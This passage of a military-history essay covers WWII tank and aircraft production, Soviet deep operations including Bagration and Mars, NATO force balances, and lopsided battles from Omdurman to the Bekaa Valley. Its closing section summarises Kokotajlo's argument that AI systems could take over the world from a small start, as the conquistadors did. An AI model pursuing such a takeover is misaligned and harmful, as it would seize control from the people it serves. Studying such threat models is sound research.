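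The T-34 and the Sherman also had drawbacks, and their crews suffered for them. After the German invasion, the Soviet Union dropped a planned successor to the T-34 and kept the T-34's original 76 mm gun until early 1944, by which time it could no longer reliably penetrate the newest German tanks from the front. Most Shermans still had a 75 mm gun with the same problem when the Allies landed in Normandy.

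Simple designs were not always reliable, either. When the Americans tested a T-34 in 1942, dust got past its poor air filter and ruined the engine after about 340 kilometers. The Sherman was probably the most dependable of the four, which mattered because it could not go back across an ocean for repair. The Panther's weak point was its final drive, the gears that carry power to the tracks. The French army, which used Panthers after the war, found that the final drives lasted about 150 kilometers on average.

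Breakdowns mattered more than price for the Panther. Germany's older medium tank, the Panzer IV, cost about 103,000 marks, and a Panther cost only 1.13 times as much. Under the square law, the Panther was the better purchase if it was more than 1.13², or about 1.3, times as effective. But if breakdowns kept half the Panthers out of a battle and all the Panzer IVs arrived, a Panther would have to be about five times as effective. The Tiger, at 2.4 times the price of a Panzer IV, had to be nearly six times as effective even if none broke down.

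However, elaborate designs do not explain most of Germany's tank shortage. The Soviet Union was already building far more tanks than Germany in 1942, before the Panther entered production. Germany did not lack modern machinery either. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) found in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* that German and American metalworking firms used similar types of machines, although in different proportions.

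### Germany's "armament miracle"

According to a well-known account, German industry was inefficient until Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. Speer cut the number of weapon types and limited design changes, and fixed prices replaced contracts that repaid a firm's costs plus a percentage. By July 1944 his ministry's index of arms production had more than tripled.

Audits of six aircraft firms suggest that German productivity gains began before Albert Speer became armament minister. Scherner and Streb, in *Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German "armament miracle"*, report that the air ministry introduced fixed prices in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate on a few types, including the Ju 88 bomber. The average labor needed to build a Ju 88 fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941, six months before Speer took office.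 Junkers, the largest producer, needed about 7,000 hours by 1942–43, but most of the improvement had come before Speer.

Fixed prices gave managers a reason to cut costs, because Junkers could keep much of what it saved until the next price review. The new price then held for six batches. Its workers had little time to become experts, since the firm lost between a fifth and a third of them each year. As at Boeing, managers did much of the learning, by introducing assembly lines and refining production methods. But fixed prices cannot have been essential, since productivity also rose at American aircraft makers. Most of their contracts covered their costs and added a set fee, which gave them little reason to save.

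Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg shows what a firm lost by switching designs. It went from building whole He 111 bombers to making wings for the Ju 88, and then to the He 177 bomber. In the year of the second change, sales per manual worker fell by about a quarter. The new design was not the only disruption, because the plant was also taking in large numbers of concentration camp prisoners at the time. They made up 53% of its manual workers by March 1944.

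Factories and workers also contributed to higher output. In *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010) found that investment in aircraft plants had begun before the war. Firms with spare machines in 1939 then needed people to run them, and increasingly used foreign and forced labor.

Speer's index made the break in 1942 look sharper than it was. His officials used the low output of January and February 1942 as the baseline, and later figures probably included repaired aircraft and goods from occupied countries. *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) extended the argument to the whole arms industry and found no break in 1942. Speer's ministry can more plausibly take credit for the surge of 1944, when aircraft output by weight doubled between February and July. By then, Germany was putting most of its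 effort into fighters, which are smaller and easier to build than bombers.

### How long mobilization took

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. A hundred days later, the American armed forces had ordered 343 planes. According to Field, American mobilization peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after Roosevelt's call. Aircraft output peaked the following March. Germany took about as long to get the Ju 88 into efficient production. It chose the plane for mass production in May 1938 and was building it efficiently by the end of 1941.

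When the United States entered the war after Pearl Harbor, it had spent only about 5% of its 1940 to 1945 defense total and built one in twelve of the aircraft it would produce in those years. It had a start on factories, largely because Britain and France had by 1940 ordered more than 6,000 American aircraft and invested $72 million in American plants. By one estimate, this brought large-scale production forward by a year.

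Wartime factories also had existing designs to work from. The B-24 bomber and the P-47 and P-51 fighters had all flown before Pearl Harbor, and the T-34 tank was in production a year before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The US Army asked for the B-29 design in early 1940, but the bomber did not fly until September 1942 or enter combat until June 1944. Germany began work on the Panther tank in late 1941, after encountering the T-34, and sent it into battle at Kursk about a year and a half later, before it was reliable.

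## How Soviet doctrine put numbers to use

The Soviet Union built far more tanks and guns than Germany, but for most of the war its advantage in soldiers at the front was modest. *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945* (Glantz, 2001) puts the ratio of Red Army to Axis troops in the theater at 0.7 when Germany invaded in June 1941, 1.4 in June 1942, 1.7 in July 1943, 1.9 in June 1944 and 2.8 in January 1945. An advantage of less than two to one, spread evenly over a front of more than a thousand miles, would seldom have broken a prepared defense. Soviet doctrine called for concentrating forces to reach five or ten to one at a few chosen points, and exploiting the gaps before the enemy could close them.

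### Deep operations

In the First World War, attackers often broke into the enemy's trenches, but the defender's reserves usually arrived by rail before men on foot could get much further. Soviet theorists worked on this problem between 1929 and 1936, when their army was still mostly infantry and cavalry. According to *The Evolution of Soviet Tank and Mechanized Forces*, they disagreed about what tanks should do after breaking through. Some wanted the tanks to turn at once and destroy the defenders piecemeal. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the army's leading commanders, and others wanted them to drive on into the enemy's rear, which would make the troops at the front easier to destroy. This idea became the deep operation, an attack on the whole depth of a defense instead of only its front line. Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937, and the army relearned much of the method during the Second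 World War.

By 1944 Soviet commanders considered a double envelopment the best way to destroy a large force. Connor (1987), in *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations*, describes five stages:

1. Infantry and artillery break through the forward defenses, usually in two places.
2. Tank forces pass through the gaps and meet behind the enemy.
3. Other troops close an inner ring around the trapped force.
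4. The tank forces form an outer ring to stop any rescue.
5. The advance continues while the inner ring destroys the trapped force.

A Soviet commander arranged his troops in echelons, or successive waves. The first echelon made the breakthrough and the second passed through it. Each level of command also had a mobile force with its own target depth. A tank brigade with some infantry and engineers might go 50 to 60 kilometers, a tank corps 100 to 150, and a tank army 200 to 250.

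Under the square law, a force that fights in successive groups loses much of its strength. Echelons reduce this loss because, if the first wave succeeds, the second meets mainly headquarters, supply columns and reserves still on the move rather than the same defenders.

### Correlation of forces and planning norms

Soviet staffs planned an attack by calculating the correlation of forces, a comparison of the men and weapons on each side. (Political writers also used the term for the wider balance between socialist and capitalist countries.) Counting divisions alone could mislead them. Connor estimates that a Soviet rifle division in 1944 was about half as effective as a German infantry division, so the 118 rifle divisions in that summer's main offensive were worth about 59 German ones. They faced 38 German infantry divisions, so the Soviet advantage was about 3 to 1 by count but only about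 1.6 to 1 by Connor's estimate.

The Soviet division was weaker partly by design. It had fewer supporting weapons of its own because the army kept much of its artillery at higher levels and attached it to whichever divisions were making the main attack. This let commanders concentrate guns quickly where they wanted them.

Planners used norms to convert the desired ratio into requirements, such as guns per kilometer of front, ammunition per gun and the expected number of wounded. For the summer offensive of 1944, divisions stocked five units of fire (a unit being a weapon's standard load of ammunition) and fourteen days of rations. Planners expected each division to need 275 tons of supplies a day, less than half the American figure of 600. They prepared for heavy losses much as they did for fuel consumption, providing 294,000 hospital beds, enough for 18% of the force.

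### Operation Bagration

That offensive, Operation Bagration, began on June 22, 1944, against Army Group Center, the German force holding Belorussia. In April the Soviet high command, the Stavka, had concluded that its forces were still too weak to attack along the whole front at once, so it chose to strike the German army groups one after another. It assigned this attack to four fronts, as the Soviets called their groups of armies, which were to break through in six places. Connor gives the following figures.

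| | Soviet advantage overall | Share of Soviet force in the six sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 to 1 | 65% |
| Guns and mortars | 8 to 1 | 63% |
| Tanks and assault guns | 10 to 1 | 76% |
| Aircraft | 4 to 1 | 73% |

In the breakthrough sectors, he puts the Soviet advantage at about 10 to 1.

These ratios depend on which forces are counted as part of the battle. The ratio for guns looks too high, because Connor also gives the Germans about 9,500 guns and mortars, and eight times that would be most of the Soviet total for the whole eastern front. For tanks, *Operation Bagration* in The National Interest cites German records of 495, and Connor puts the Soviet total at 4,000 to 5,200, so 8 or 10 to 1 is plausible. The Hoover Institution gives 7 to 1. For men, a conference volume, *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, gives 2.4 million against 1.4 million, or only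 1.7 to 1.

Simple arithmetic shows how concentration works. If an attacker with an overall advantage of R puts a share p of his men into certain sectors, and the defender has a share q of his own men there, the local advantage is

R × p / q.

With R = 3 and p = 0.65, a local advantage of 10 means that q was about 0.2, so the Germans had only a fifth of their men where the Soviets had two thirds of theirs. Along the rest of the front, the Soviet advantage was only about 1.3 to 1. If the Germans had known the six sectors and moved their men to match, the local advantage would have fallen back to 3 to 1. Hiding the concentration therefore increased the advantage at those points as much as tripling the number of attackers would have.

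The Soviet term for such deception is *maskirovka*. German intelligence expected the main attack in Ukraine and watched for the five Soviet tank armies it knew of, all in the south. The Stavka left most of them there, secretly raised a sixth, and moved the 5th Guards Tank Army north only in mid-June. Troops far to the north and south of Belorussia staged fake concentrations, each meant to look like an army of eight or nine divisions. At first only five people besides Stalin knew the whole plan. Officers told the troops that they would defend their sector until an offensive began from the south, then join it. Units moved mainly at night and kept off the radio.

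The deception worked well enough. In May the Germans took away the panzer corps that could have served as Army Group Center's reserve. The army group expected to face between 400 and 1,800 tanks, less than half the real number. Its front-line armies noticed preparations, and one predicted the right day, but they expected local attacks. Hitler made matters worse by declaring six cities fortresses, which tied down at least a division each, and by forbidding work on defensive lines further back.

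Soviet commanders also changed the plan where it failed. North of Bobruisk, the 3rd Army gained only two kilometers in its chosen sector, so its commander sent his tank corps through a neighboring sector where the infantry had done better. Near Orsha, where the defense held, the Stavka's representative redirected a tank army to a gap farther north. Soviet troops closed a ring at Vitebsk on June 25 and another at Bobruisk on June 27, which trapped about 70,000 men. They entered Minsk on July 3, several days ahead of schedule, and trapped 105,000 more men east of the city. By the end of August, the Red Army had advanced almost 600 kilometers.

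Connor puts German losses in the first three weeks at 300,000 to 350,000 men and 25 to 28 divisions. Library of War's *Operation Bagration*, citing Russian archives, puts Soviet losses over the whole operation higher, at about 178,000 killed and 590,000 wounded. The Red Army suffered at least 1.5 casualties for every German one. But most Soviet casualties were wounded men, many of whom could return to duty, while Connor's figures for the individual pockets suggest that nearly 300,000 Germans were killed or captured. Encirclement therefore caused the Germans more permanent losses than the Soviets, even though the Soviets were attacking.

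### Operation Mars

Nineteen months earlier, a large Soviet offensive had failed badly. In November 1942 General Georgy Zhukov attacked the Rzhev salient, a German-held bulge west of Moscow about 150 kilometers across, from several sides at once. The attackers had 667,000 men and more than 1,900 tanks, according to notes by the war-game publisher John Tiller Software, drawn from a book by Glantz.

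Glantz's article *Counterpoint to Stalingrad* describes the battle in detail. On the eastern side, more than 200,000 Soviet troops with 500 tanks attacked 40,000 Germans, outnumbering them five to one. In most places the infantry made no progress. One division crossed the frozen Vazuza River, and Zhukov tried to push a tank corps, a cavalry corps and a rifle corps through its small foothold, along two dirt roads under shellfire. The tanks arrived half a day late and the cavalry later still. Some of them got through between fortified villages that the infantry had not taken, but they soon outran their artillery and the Germans cut them off.

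On the western side, a mechanized corps drove nearly 30 kilometers into the German rear. The army commander then sent his reserve brigades to attack the town of Belyi instead of using them to support the breakthrough. The Germans had time to bring up three panzer divisions and encircled about 40,000 men. In December Zhukov attacked again on the Vazuza with almost 350 tanks and lost about 300 of them in two days.

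The article puts Soviet casualties at nearly half a million, but Glantz's later book lowered the figure to about 335,000. German losses were around 40,000. Even by the lower figure, the Soviets lost eight men for every German lost, and about half of their attacking force.

The Soviets concentrated their forces less in Operation Mars than in 1944. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that Mars opened with thirteen separate attacks, each smaller than any in the Stalingrad offensive begun six days earlier. The Russian historian Aleksey Isayev thinks attacking everywhere could not work against an enemy with motorized reserves. The Germans inside the salient could move the same reserves from one threatened sector to another. They had also expected an attack and had spent months fortifying the villages and clearing fields of fire.

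Artillery was another difference. According to the encyclopedia article *Operation Mars*, Zhukov's guns received less than one load of ammunition, while those at Stalingrad received 2.5 to 4.5 loads. Fog and snow also hid many targets from Zhukov's gunners. Some of the main attacks stalled in both Mars and Bagration, but in Mars in 1942 Zhukov sent tanks in to open a gap, while in Bagration in 1944 they usually went where the infantry had already opened one.

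The shortage of shells is also evidence in a dispute over the aim of Mars. Zhukov later called it a diversion to keep German troops away from Stalingrad, and Weapons and Warfare notes that other Soviet accounts agreed. Glantz argues that it was at least as important as the Stalingrad offensive, because the Soviets had more men and tanks near Moscow than in the south. The shortage suggests that Mars was less important than Stalingrad, but an attack on this scale used a great many men and much equipment for a diversion.

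The Stalingrad offensive is in some ways a better comparison for Operation Mars, the failed attack near Rzhev, than Bagration is, because the Red Army launched Mars and the Stalingrad offensive in the same month, November 1942. It succeeded at Stalingrad with fewer troops by breaking through the weaker Romanian armies on either side of the German one. The quality of the defenders and the choice of where to attack therefore mattered more than the size of the attacking force.

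### Losses and skill from 1941 to 1944

Glantz's figures for Red Army casualties show how far its performance changed.

| Year | All casualties | Killed, missing or captured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 (from June) | 4.3 million | 3.0 million | 69% |
| 1942 | 7.1 million | 3.0 million | 42% |
| 1943 | 7.5 million | 2.0 million | 26% |
| 1944 | 6.5 million | 1.4 million | 22% |
| 1945 (to May) | 2.8 million | 0.6 million | 22% |

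The official total of permanent Soviet losses is 10 million, though Glantz believes the true number was 14.7 million. He puts German losses in the east at about 10.8 million dead, missing, disabled or captured, including those who surrendered at the end of the war.

The ratio of Soviet to German permanent losses fell sharply between 1942 and 1944. By September 1942 the Soviets had lost roughly five million men, if losses in 1942 were spread evenly over the year. Germany had lost 922,000 on all fronts since 1939, so the ratio was more than five to one against the Red Army. From June to November 1944, Germany lost 903,000 men in the east, while the Soviets lost perhaps 700,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the German figures include disabled men and the Soviet ones do not.

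The Red Army improved partly because the Stavka, the Soviet high command, learned from experience. In 1941 the Stavka ordered repeated counterattacks that its officers lacked the experience to carry out. In early 1943 it was still trying to destroy all three German army groups at once, until a German counterattack in Ukraine threw its overextended armies back. By 1944 it set aims closer to what its forces could achieve. The army also had better radios, and more than 200,000 American trucks to carry infantry and supplies behind the tanks. Glantz thinks every Soviet offensive would have stalled sooner without Lend-Lease trucks and railway equipment. The Red Army took about a week to destroy the Minsk pocket in 1944, compared with almost two months for a pocket of similar size at Stalingrad.

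The rest came from German decline. Germany had replaced only a tenth of the million men it lost in the winter before Bagration, and many of its infantry battalions were down to 300 men. It is impossible to separate the two causes using casualty figures alone. But however weak the Germans were, the Soviets could not have used their 1941 staffs and equipment to supply and redirect tank armies 200 kilometers behind German lines.

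### The force facing NATO

After the war, the Soviet Union prepared to use the same method in Central Europe. It kept about twenty divisions in East Germany, with further echelons to follow from Poland, Czechoslovakia and the western Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Western analysts saw that it had revived the wartime mobile group under the name "operational maneuver group". The Marine Corps Association's *Seven Principles of Soviet Tactical Doctrine* lists superiority over the enemy "at the decisive time and place", which does not require superiority everywhere.

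Western governments disagreed for decades about how large the Soviet advantage was. In the 1950s, NATO officials often compared 175 Soviet divisions with about 25 of their own. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked on the question at the Pentagon in the 1960s, argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that this count was misleading. Many Soviet divisions existed largely on paper, and an American division was much larger and had far more support.

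The US Army later scored divisions by the number and quality of their weapons, in units called "armored division equivalents". John Mearsheimer used these scores in *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982). The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had about twice as many divisions in Central Europe as NATO, but only about 1.2 times as much strength by this measure. Mearsheimer concluded that NATO could probably stop an attack. Eliot Cohen objected in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988) that such optimism gave too little weight to Soviet doctrine and to the attacker's freedom to choose when to attack.

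Better counts of total forces could not show how large an advantage the Pact would have where it attacked. By the formula for Bagration, an overall advantage of only 1.2 to 1, with the same concentration as in 1944, would have given the Pact about 3.9 to 1 in its chosen sectors. If NATO had seen the attack coming and matched the concentration, the ratio there would have stayed at 1.2 to 1. The local ratio therefore depended heavily on warning time and on how quickly NATO governments would act on a warning.

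### Ogarkov's warning

New sensors could give NATO that warning, and new weapons could let it strike the echelons on their way to the front. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, was the best-known Soviet officer to say so. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, he said that long-range guided weapons linked to automated reconnaissance could make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect.

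CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that Soviet theorists saw this combination as a threat to their plans against NATO, which relied on superior troop numbers and attacks in echelons. They had reason to worry, since American doctrine by then called for striking the second echelon before it could join the battle, as Dima Adamsky describes in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*.

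Bagration had needed about 5,000 trainloads of troops and supplies, which the Soviets could hide largely because their control of the air kept German aircraft from observing the build-up. But airborne radar could reveal such movements from well behind NATO's lines. Tanks packed onto a few roads would also be easier to find and hit than tanks spread out along a front. Even a delay could be serious, because under the square law, two equal echelons that had to fight the same defenders separately would have only half the strength they would have together.

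Ogarkov wanted the Soviet Union to invest more in such technology, and he lost his post that September. Most of the American systems that worried him were still in development, and nobody had yet used them against a large army.

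## When superior capability won and when it came too late

Ogarkov expected better weapons to make large Soviet armies much less useful, and some precedents supported him. Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940 with fewer tanks and guns than its opponents, and Israel destroyed most of a larger Egyptian air force in a day in 1967. But Germany lost the Second World War even though, by the end, it had the first operational jet fighter, the most advanced submarine and the only ballistic missile. These cases differ mostly in timing, in how many of the better weapons reached the fight with crews and fuel, and in whether the larger side could respond.

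### Winning before the larger side could mobilize

When Germany attacked in the west on May 10, 1940, it had about 135 divisions against roughly 150 French, British, Belgian and Dutch ones. It was also well behind in heavy ground weapons.

| | Allies | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 4,204 | 2,493 |
| Artillery guns | 13,974 | 7,378 |
| Bombers and fighters in the west | 1,448 | 2,779 |

The Allied tank figure comes from the blog Chris Intel Corner (2013), which takes it from the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser. It includes 330 British tanks still on their way. The German tank figure and the artillery figures are from History Learning Site, and the aircraft figures are from Weapons and Warfare.

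German tanks were no better than Allied ones in 1940. According to Chris Intel Corner, Germany relied mainly on the Panzer I, which had only two machine guns, and the Panzer II, which had a 20 mm gun, while many Allied tanks carried guns of 37 mm or more. Germany's one clear material advantage was in the air, and it came from how each side deployed its aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, France had more combat aircraft than Germany, but only a quarter of them were operational on the Western Front. Britain kept most of its aircraft at home. In *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze writes that Germany had only a bare superiority in the air, which it achieved only by committing the whole Luftwaffe to the first assault at very high risk.

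The Germans concentrated their tanks in the same way, sending seven of their ten panzer divisions through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French considered a poor route for tanks. Meanwhile, the best Allied troops moved north into Belgium to meet what they took for the main attack. Germany had only about 0.6 times as many tanks as the Allies. But by the concentration formula used for Operation Bagration, if it had sent 70% of them to a sector where the Allies had 10% of theirs, it would have outnumbered them there by about 4 to 1.

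German troops crossed the river Meuse on May 13. The next day General Heinz Guderian turned his tanks west without waiting for the infantry, and a week after the crossing they reached the English Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. The French army had trained for what it called the methodical battle, in which commanders assembled their firepower step by step under central control. By the time French commanders had organized a counterattack against a German position, the tanks had usually moved on.

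Germany could not have kept this up for long. Chris Intel Corner counts 839 German tanks lost in May and June, about a third of those Germany started with. France and Britain together had a larger economy than Germany, and most of the aircraft they had ordered from the United States had not yet arrived. If the French army had held on through the summer, it would have had better equipment and faced a weaker opponent.

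Germany tried again in the Soviet Union a year later. Weapons and Warfare quotes Frieser's judgment that the French campaign was an improvised blitzkrieg that succeeded and the Russian campaign a planned one that failed. The German army inflicted far greater losses in 1941 than in 1940. But Moscow was about 1,000 kilometers from the German starting line, compared with about 250 from the Meuse to the Channel, and the Soviet Union had the space, factories and reserves to replace what it lost.

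Israel's air strikes of June 5, 1967, worked even faster. Israel had about 200 combat aircraft to Egypt's roughly 420, and Syria and Jordan were also hostile. Israeli pilots flew low to avoid radar and reached the Egyptian airfields at 8:45 a.m. Cairo time, when the dawn patrols had landed and many senior officers were on their way to work. They bombed the runways first, sometimes with bombs built to break up concrete, and then destroyed the stranded aircraft. Only twelve fighters stayed behind to defend Israel. Ground crews could refuel and rearm an aircraft in under ten minutes, so each one could fly several missions that day. By evening Egypt had lost about 300 aircraft, while Israel had lost 19 on all fronts.

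Egypt's larger number of aircraft helped it little because most of them never took off. Striking first also made numbers matter less in the carrier battles Hughes studied. Israel also needed to win quickly because its army consisted largely of reservists, whom the economy could not spare for long. Israel's advantage was temporary because the Soviet Union replaced Egypt's aircraft and supplied the air defenses that protected the Egyptian army in 1973.

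### Omdurman and the Bekaa Valley

In France and Egypt, the losing side had weapons that could have hurt the attacker if it had used them in time. In two other battles, one side could hardly hurt the other.

| | Winner's force | Loser's force | Winner's losses | Loser's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdurman, 1898 | about 25,000 men | up to 50,000 men | 291 killed and wounded | about 17,000 killed and wounded, 5,000 captured |
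| Bekaa Valley, 1982 | roughly 90 fighters in the first air battle | roughly 100 fighters, 19 missile batteries | no aircraft in air-to-air combat | about 90 aircraft, all 19 batteries |

At Omdurman, in Sudan, a British, Egyptian and Sudanese army under General Herbert Kitchener fought the Mahdists, an Islamic movement that had driven Egypt out of most of the country in the 1880s. His troops had magazine rifles that fired twelve rounds a minute, Maxim machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. Thousands of Mahdists had older rifles, but most carried swords and spears.

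The Mahdists lost about 58 men for each of Kitchener's. Under the square law, these losses imply that each of Kitchener's soldiers was nearly a hundred times as effective as a Mahdist, though four times would have been enough to offset the Mahdists' two-to-one advantage in numbers. RAND's researchers consider a ninefold advantage in effectiveness about the most to expect against a sophisticated opponent. The Khalifa, the Mahdist leader, would have needed about 250,000 men for an even chance. The calculation is only illustrative, because the square law assumes that both sides are shooting, and most of the Mahdists never got close enough to use their weapons.

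Distance explains most of the result. Winston Churchill, who was there as a cavalry officer, wrote in *The River War* that the main attack stopped about 800 yards from the British division. It got within 300 yards of Kitchener's Sudanese troops, who had only single-shot Martini-Henry rifles. Where the Mahdists could get close, numbers began to matter again. On rough ground north of the camp, they moved faster than Kitchener's Camel Corps and came within 400 yards of it, and only a gunboat saved it from destruction. Elsewhere, about 400 British lancers charged what they thought were 1,000 men and met about 2,700. In a few minutes of close fighting, the lancers lost 21 of the 48 men that Kitchener's army lost all day.

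The Khalifa had a reasonable plan to hold back much of his army until the enemy left camp and then attack from two sides. But one of his divisions chased the cavalry for miles, and the attacks came at different times. Churchill thought Kitchener's firepower would have won even if the attacks had come together. Cartwright is less certain and suggests that repeated charges might have overwhelmed the line by sheer numbers. Churchill's view seems more likely, at least for daylight attacks over open ground, because the attack he describes stopped so far from the line.

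Modern weapons had not been enough for earlier armies in Sudan. In 1883 the Mahdists destroyed a large Egyptian army under a British colonel, William Hicks, and captured hundreds of modern rifles and some field guns. Kitchener took more than two years to advance up the Nile, building a railway behind him to carry supplies. When he attacked a Mahdist camp at Atbara in April 1898, his army inflicted only about 12 casualties for each one it suffered. The ratio at Omdurman was 58 to one, largely because the Khalifa chose to attack instead of making Kitchener do so.

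Before Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, Syria had placed missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, in the east of the country. Israel flew drones toward the batteries so that the crews would switch on their radars, then fired missiles that homed in on the signals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) reports that Israel destroyed all 19 batteries without losing an aircraft. When Syrian fighters came to help, Israeli radar aircraft tracked them from takeoff, and jamming cut the pilots off from their ground controllers. Syria lost about 90 aircraft in three days of air battles and nine more to ground fire, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. Israel lost a few aircraft and helicopters that summer, but none to Syrian fighters.

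Israel and Syria had similar numbers of fighters in the air, so Israel did not defeat a larger force. The battle suggests, though, that more Syrian fighters would have made little difference, because their pilots could not find the Israeli aircraft before being fired on. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988) attributes the operation, one of the most lopsided in modern warfare, to several branches of the Israeli military working together. Because Israel had better aircraft, intelligence and crews, the result cannot confirm the Israeli chief of staff's view that the men mattered more than the machines. The victory also did not decide the wider conflict, and Israeli troops remained in Lebanon until 2000.

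### Germany's late weapons

Germany's most advanced weapons were well ahead of what the Allies had in service, but very few of them affected the fighting.

| Weapon | Number built | Number used | First used in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me 262 jet fighter | about 1,430 | perhaps 300 | summer 1944 |
| Type XXI submarine | 118 | 2 | April 1945 |
| V-2 missile | up to 6,000 | about 3,000 | September 1944 |

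The Me 262 first flew on jet power in July 1942. Engine problems delayed it more than Hitler's wish to use it as a bomber, which many accounts blame. Germany was short of nickel and chromium, which help steel withstand heat, and the substitutes wore out so fast that an engine lasted only about 10 to 25 hours. The jets also needed long runways, which Allied pilots could easily find, and were vulnerable during takeoff and landing.

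The Me 262 was more lethal, but even on April 10, 1945, one of its busiest days, it flew only about 55 sorties, far too few to offset American numbers.

The Type XXI was the first submarine designed to fight mainly underwater. Its large batteries gave it a submerged speed of about 17 knots, more than twice that of earlier German submarines. To build it quickly, Speer's ministry had inland steel firms make it in sections, which shipyards then joined. Many of the firms had never built ships, and the yards had to rework sections that did not fit. The first boats were the prototypes, so crews found the faults after mass production had begun. Training took months, and Allied aircraft mined the Baltic waters where crews trained. Only two boats left on combat patrols, both in the last days of the war, and neither sank a ship.

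The V-2 reached its targets in much larger numbers, and the Allies had no defense against it in flight. Harrison says ballistic rockets were the only class of weapon in which the Allies were behind. In that respect the V-2's advantage was as great as that of Kitchener's machine guns, but each missile did too little damage, because it carried only about a ton of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The roughly 3,000 missiles that Germany launched delivered less explosive in total than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in a single raid in March 1945. They killed about 2,700 people in Britain but had little effect on the Allied armies.

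These weapons probably would not have changed the war even if they had come a year earlier. A few hundred jets in early 1944 might have inflicted losses heavy enough to stop American daylight bombing for a while. But the Allies were developing their own jets, and the British Meteor entered service at about the same time as the Me 262. Making more jets would also have taken workers and materials from other weapons, and Germany would still have needed pilots.

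### Fuel and pilot training

By 1944 Germany could build aircraft faster than it could train pilots. In the first three years of the war, German pilots received about 240 hours of flight training before joining combat units. New pilots got about 170 hours in the year to June 1944 and about 110 after that. British and American pilots were getting more than 300 by then.

Fuel was a large part of the reason. American bombers began systematic attacks on Germany's synthetic fuel plants in May 1944. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the bombing campaigns, the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. But training hours had started falling two years earlier, when the Luftwaffe was sending instructors and training aircraft to the front and shortening courses to replace its losses. Worse-trained pilots died sooner,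 so the Luftwaffe needed more replacements and shortened courses further.

Japan had started the war with a real advantage in pilots. The naval aviators who attacked Pearl Harbor had about 700 hours of flying experience on average, more than twice as much as their American counterparts. The navy had achieved this with a very selective program that produced only about a hundred pilots a year in the 1930s, far too few to replace those who died in 1942. It kept its veterans in combat, while the US Navy sent many of its own home to teach. Japanese pilots entering combat had about 275 hours in 1944 and around 90 in 1945. (The figure of 700 hours includes flying after training, so it exaggerates the fall somewhat.)

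On June 19, 1944, in the Battle of the Philippine Sea, Japan lost about 300 aircraft and the United States lost about 30. Pilot training was one cause, along with improvements in American fighters and radar. In under three years, Japan had gone from having better pilots than the United States to having much worse ones. Its early advantage depended on a small number of skilled pilots it could not replace, while the United States had the fuel, aircraft and instructors to train tens of thousands.

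### The atomic bomb

The war's largest leap in weapon quality came from the country with the greatest industrial capacity. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Most of them built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew at first which production method would work, so the United States built full-scale plants for several at once. Copper was scarce, so one plant borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for its magnets.

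All this produced four bombs by the end of the war. Harrison notes that the United States tested one, dropped two on Japan and did not use the fourth. A raid by 279 B-29 bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 and killed perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 people. In August, one B-29 killed a comparable number at Hiroshima with one bomb.

The Manhattan Project took less than 1% of American war spending. Germany judged in 1942 that it could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and kept its own program small. It could afford only one large, risky project, and that was the V-2 rocket. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the V-2 program cost about a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project, in an economy less than a third the size of the American one. The United States built the bomb, the even more expensive B-29 and the world's largest navy at the same time.

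Historians dispute how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima, and American submarines, mines and bombers had already cut Japan off from most of its imports. The bombs may have shortened the war considerably, but the United States could drop them because its superior numbers had let it capture islands within B-29 range of Japan. The bomb came too late for the war in Europe, which ended ten weeks before the first test.

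### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

In the Spanish conquests, very small forces seem to have defeated enormous ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and captured its ruler.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the organization AI Impacts, uses these cases to argue that AI systems would need neither more power than the rest of the world combined nor an irresistible technological advantage to take control of the world against people's wishes. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

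Kokotajlo starts from how limited the Europeans' advantages were. Aztecs and Incas killed armored Spaniards, gunpowder was scarce, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. The conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and often fought one another. Cortés was disobeying the governor of Cuba and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of conquest. If so, an AI that was somewhat better than its opponents in technology and cunning might be able to take over from a very small start.

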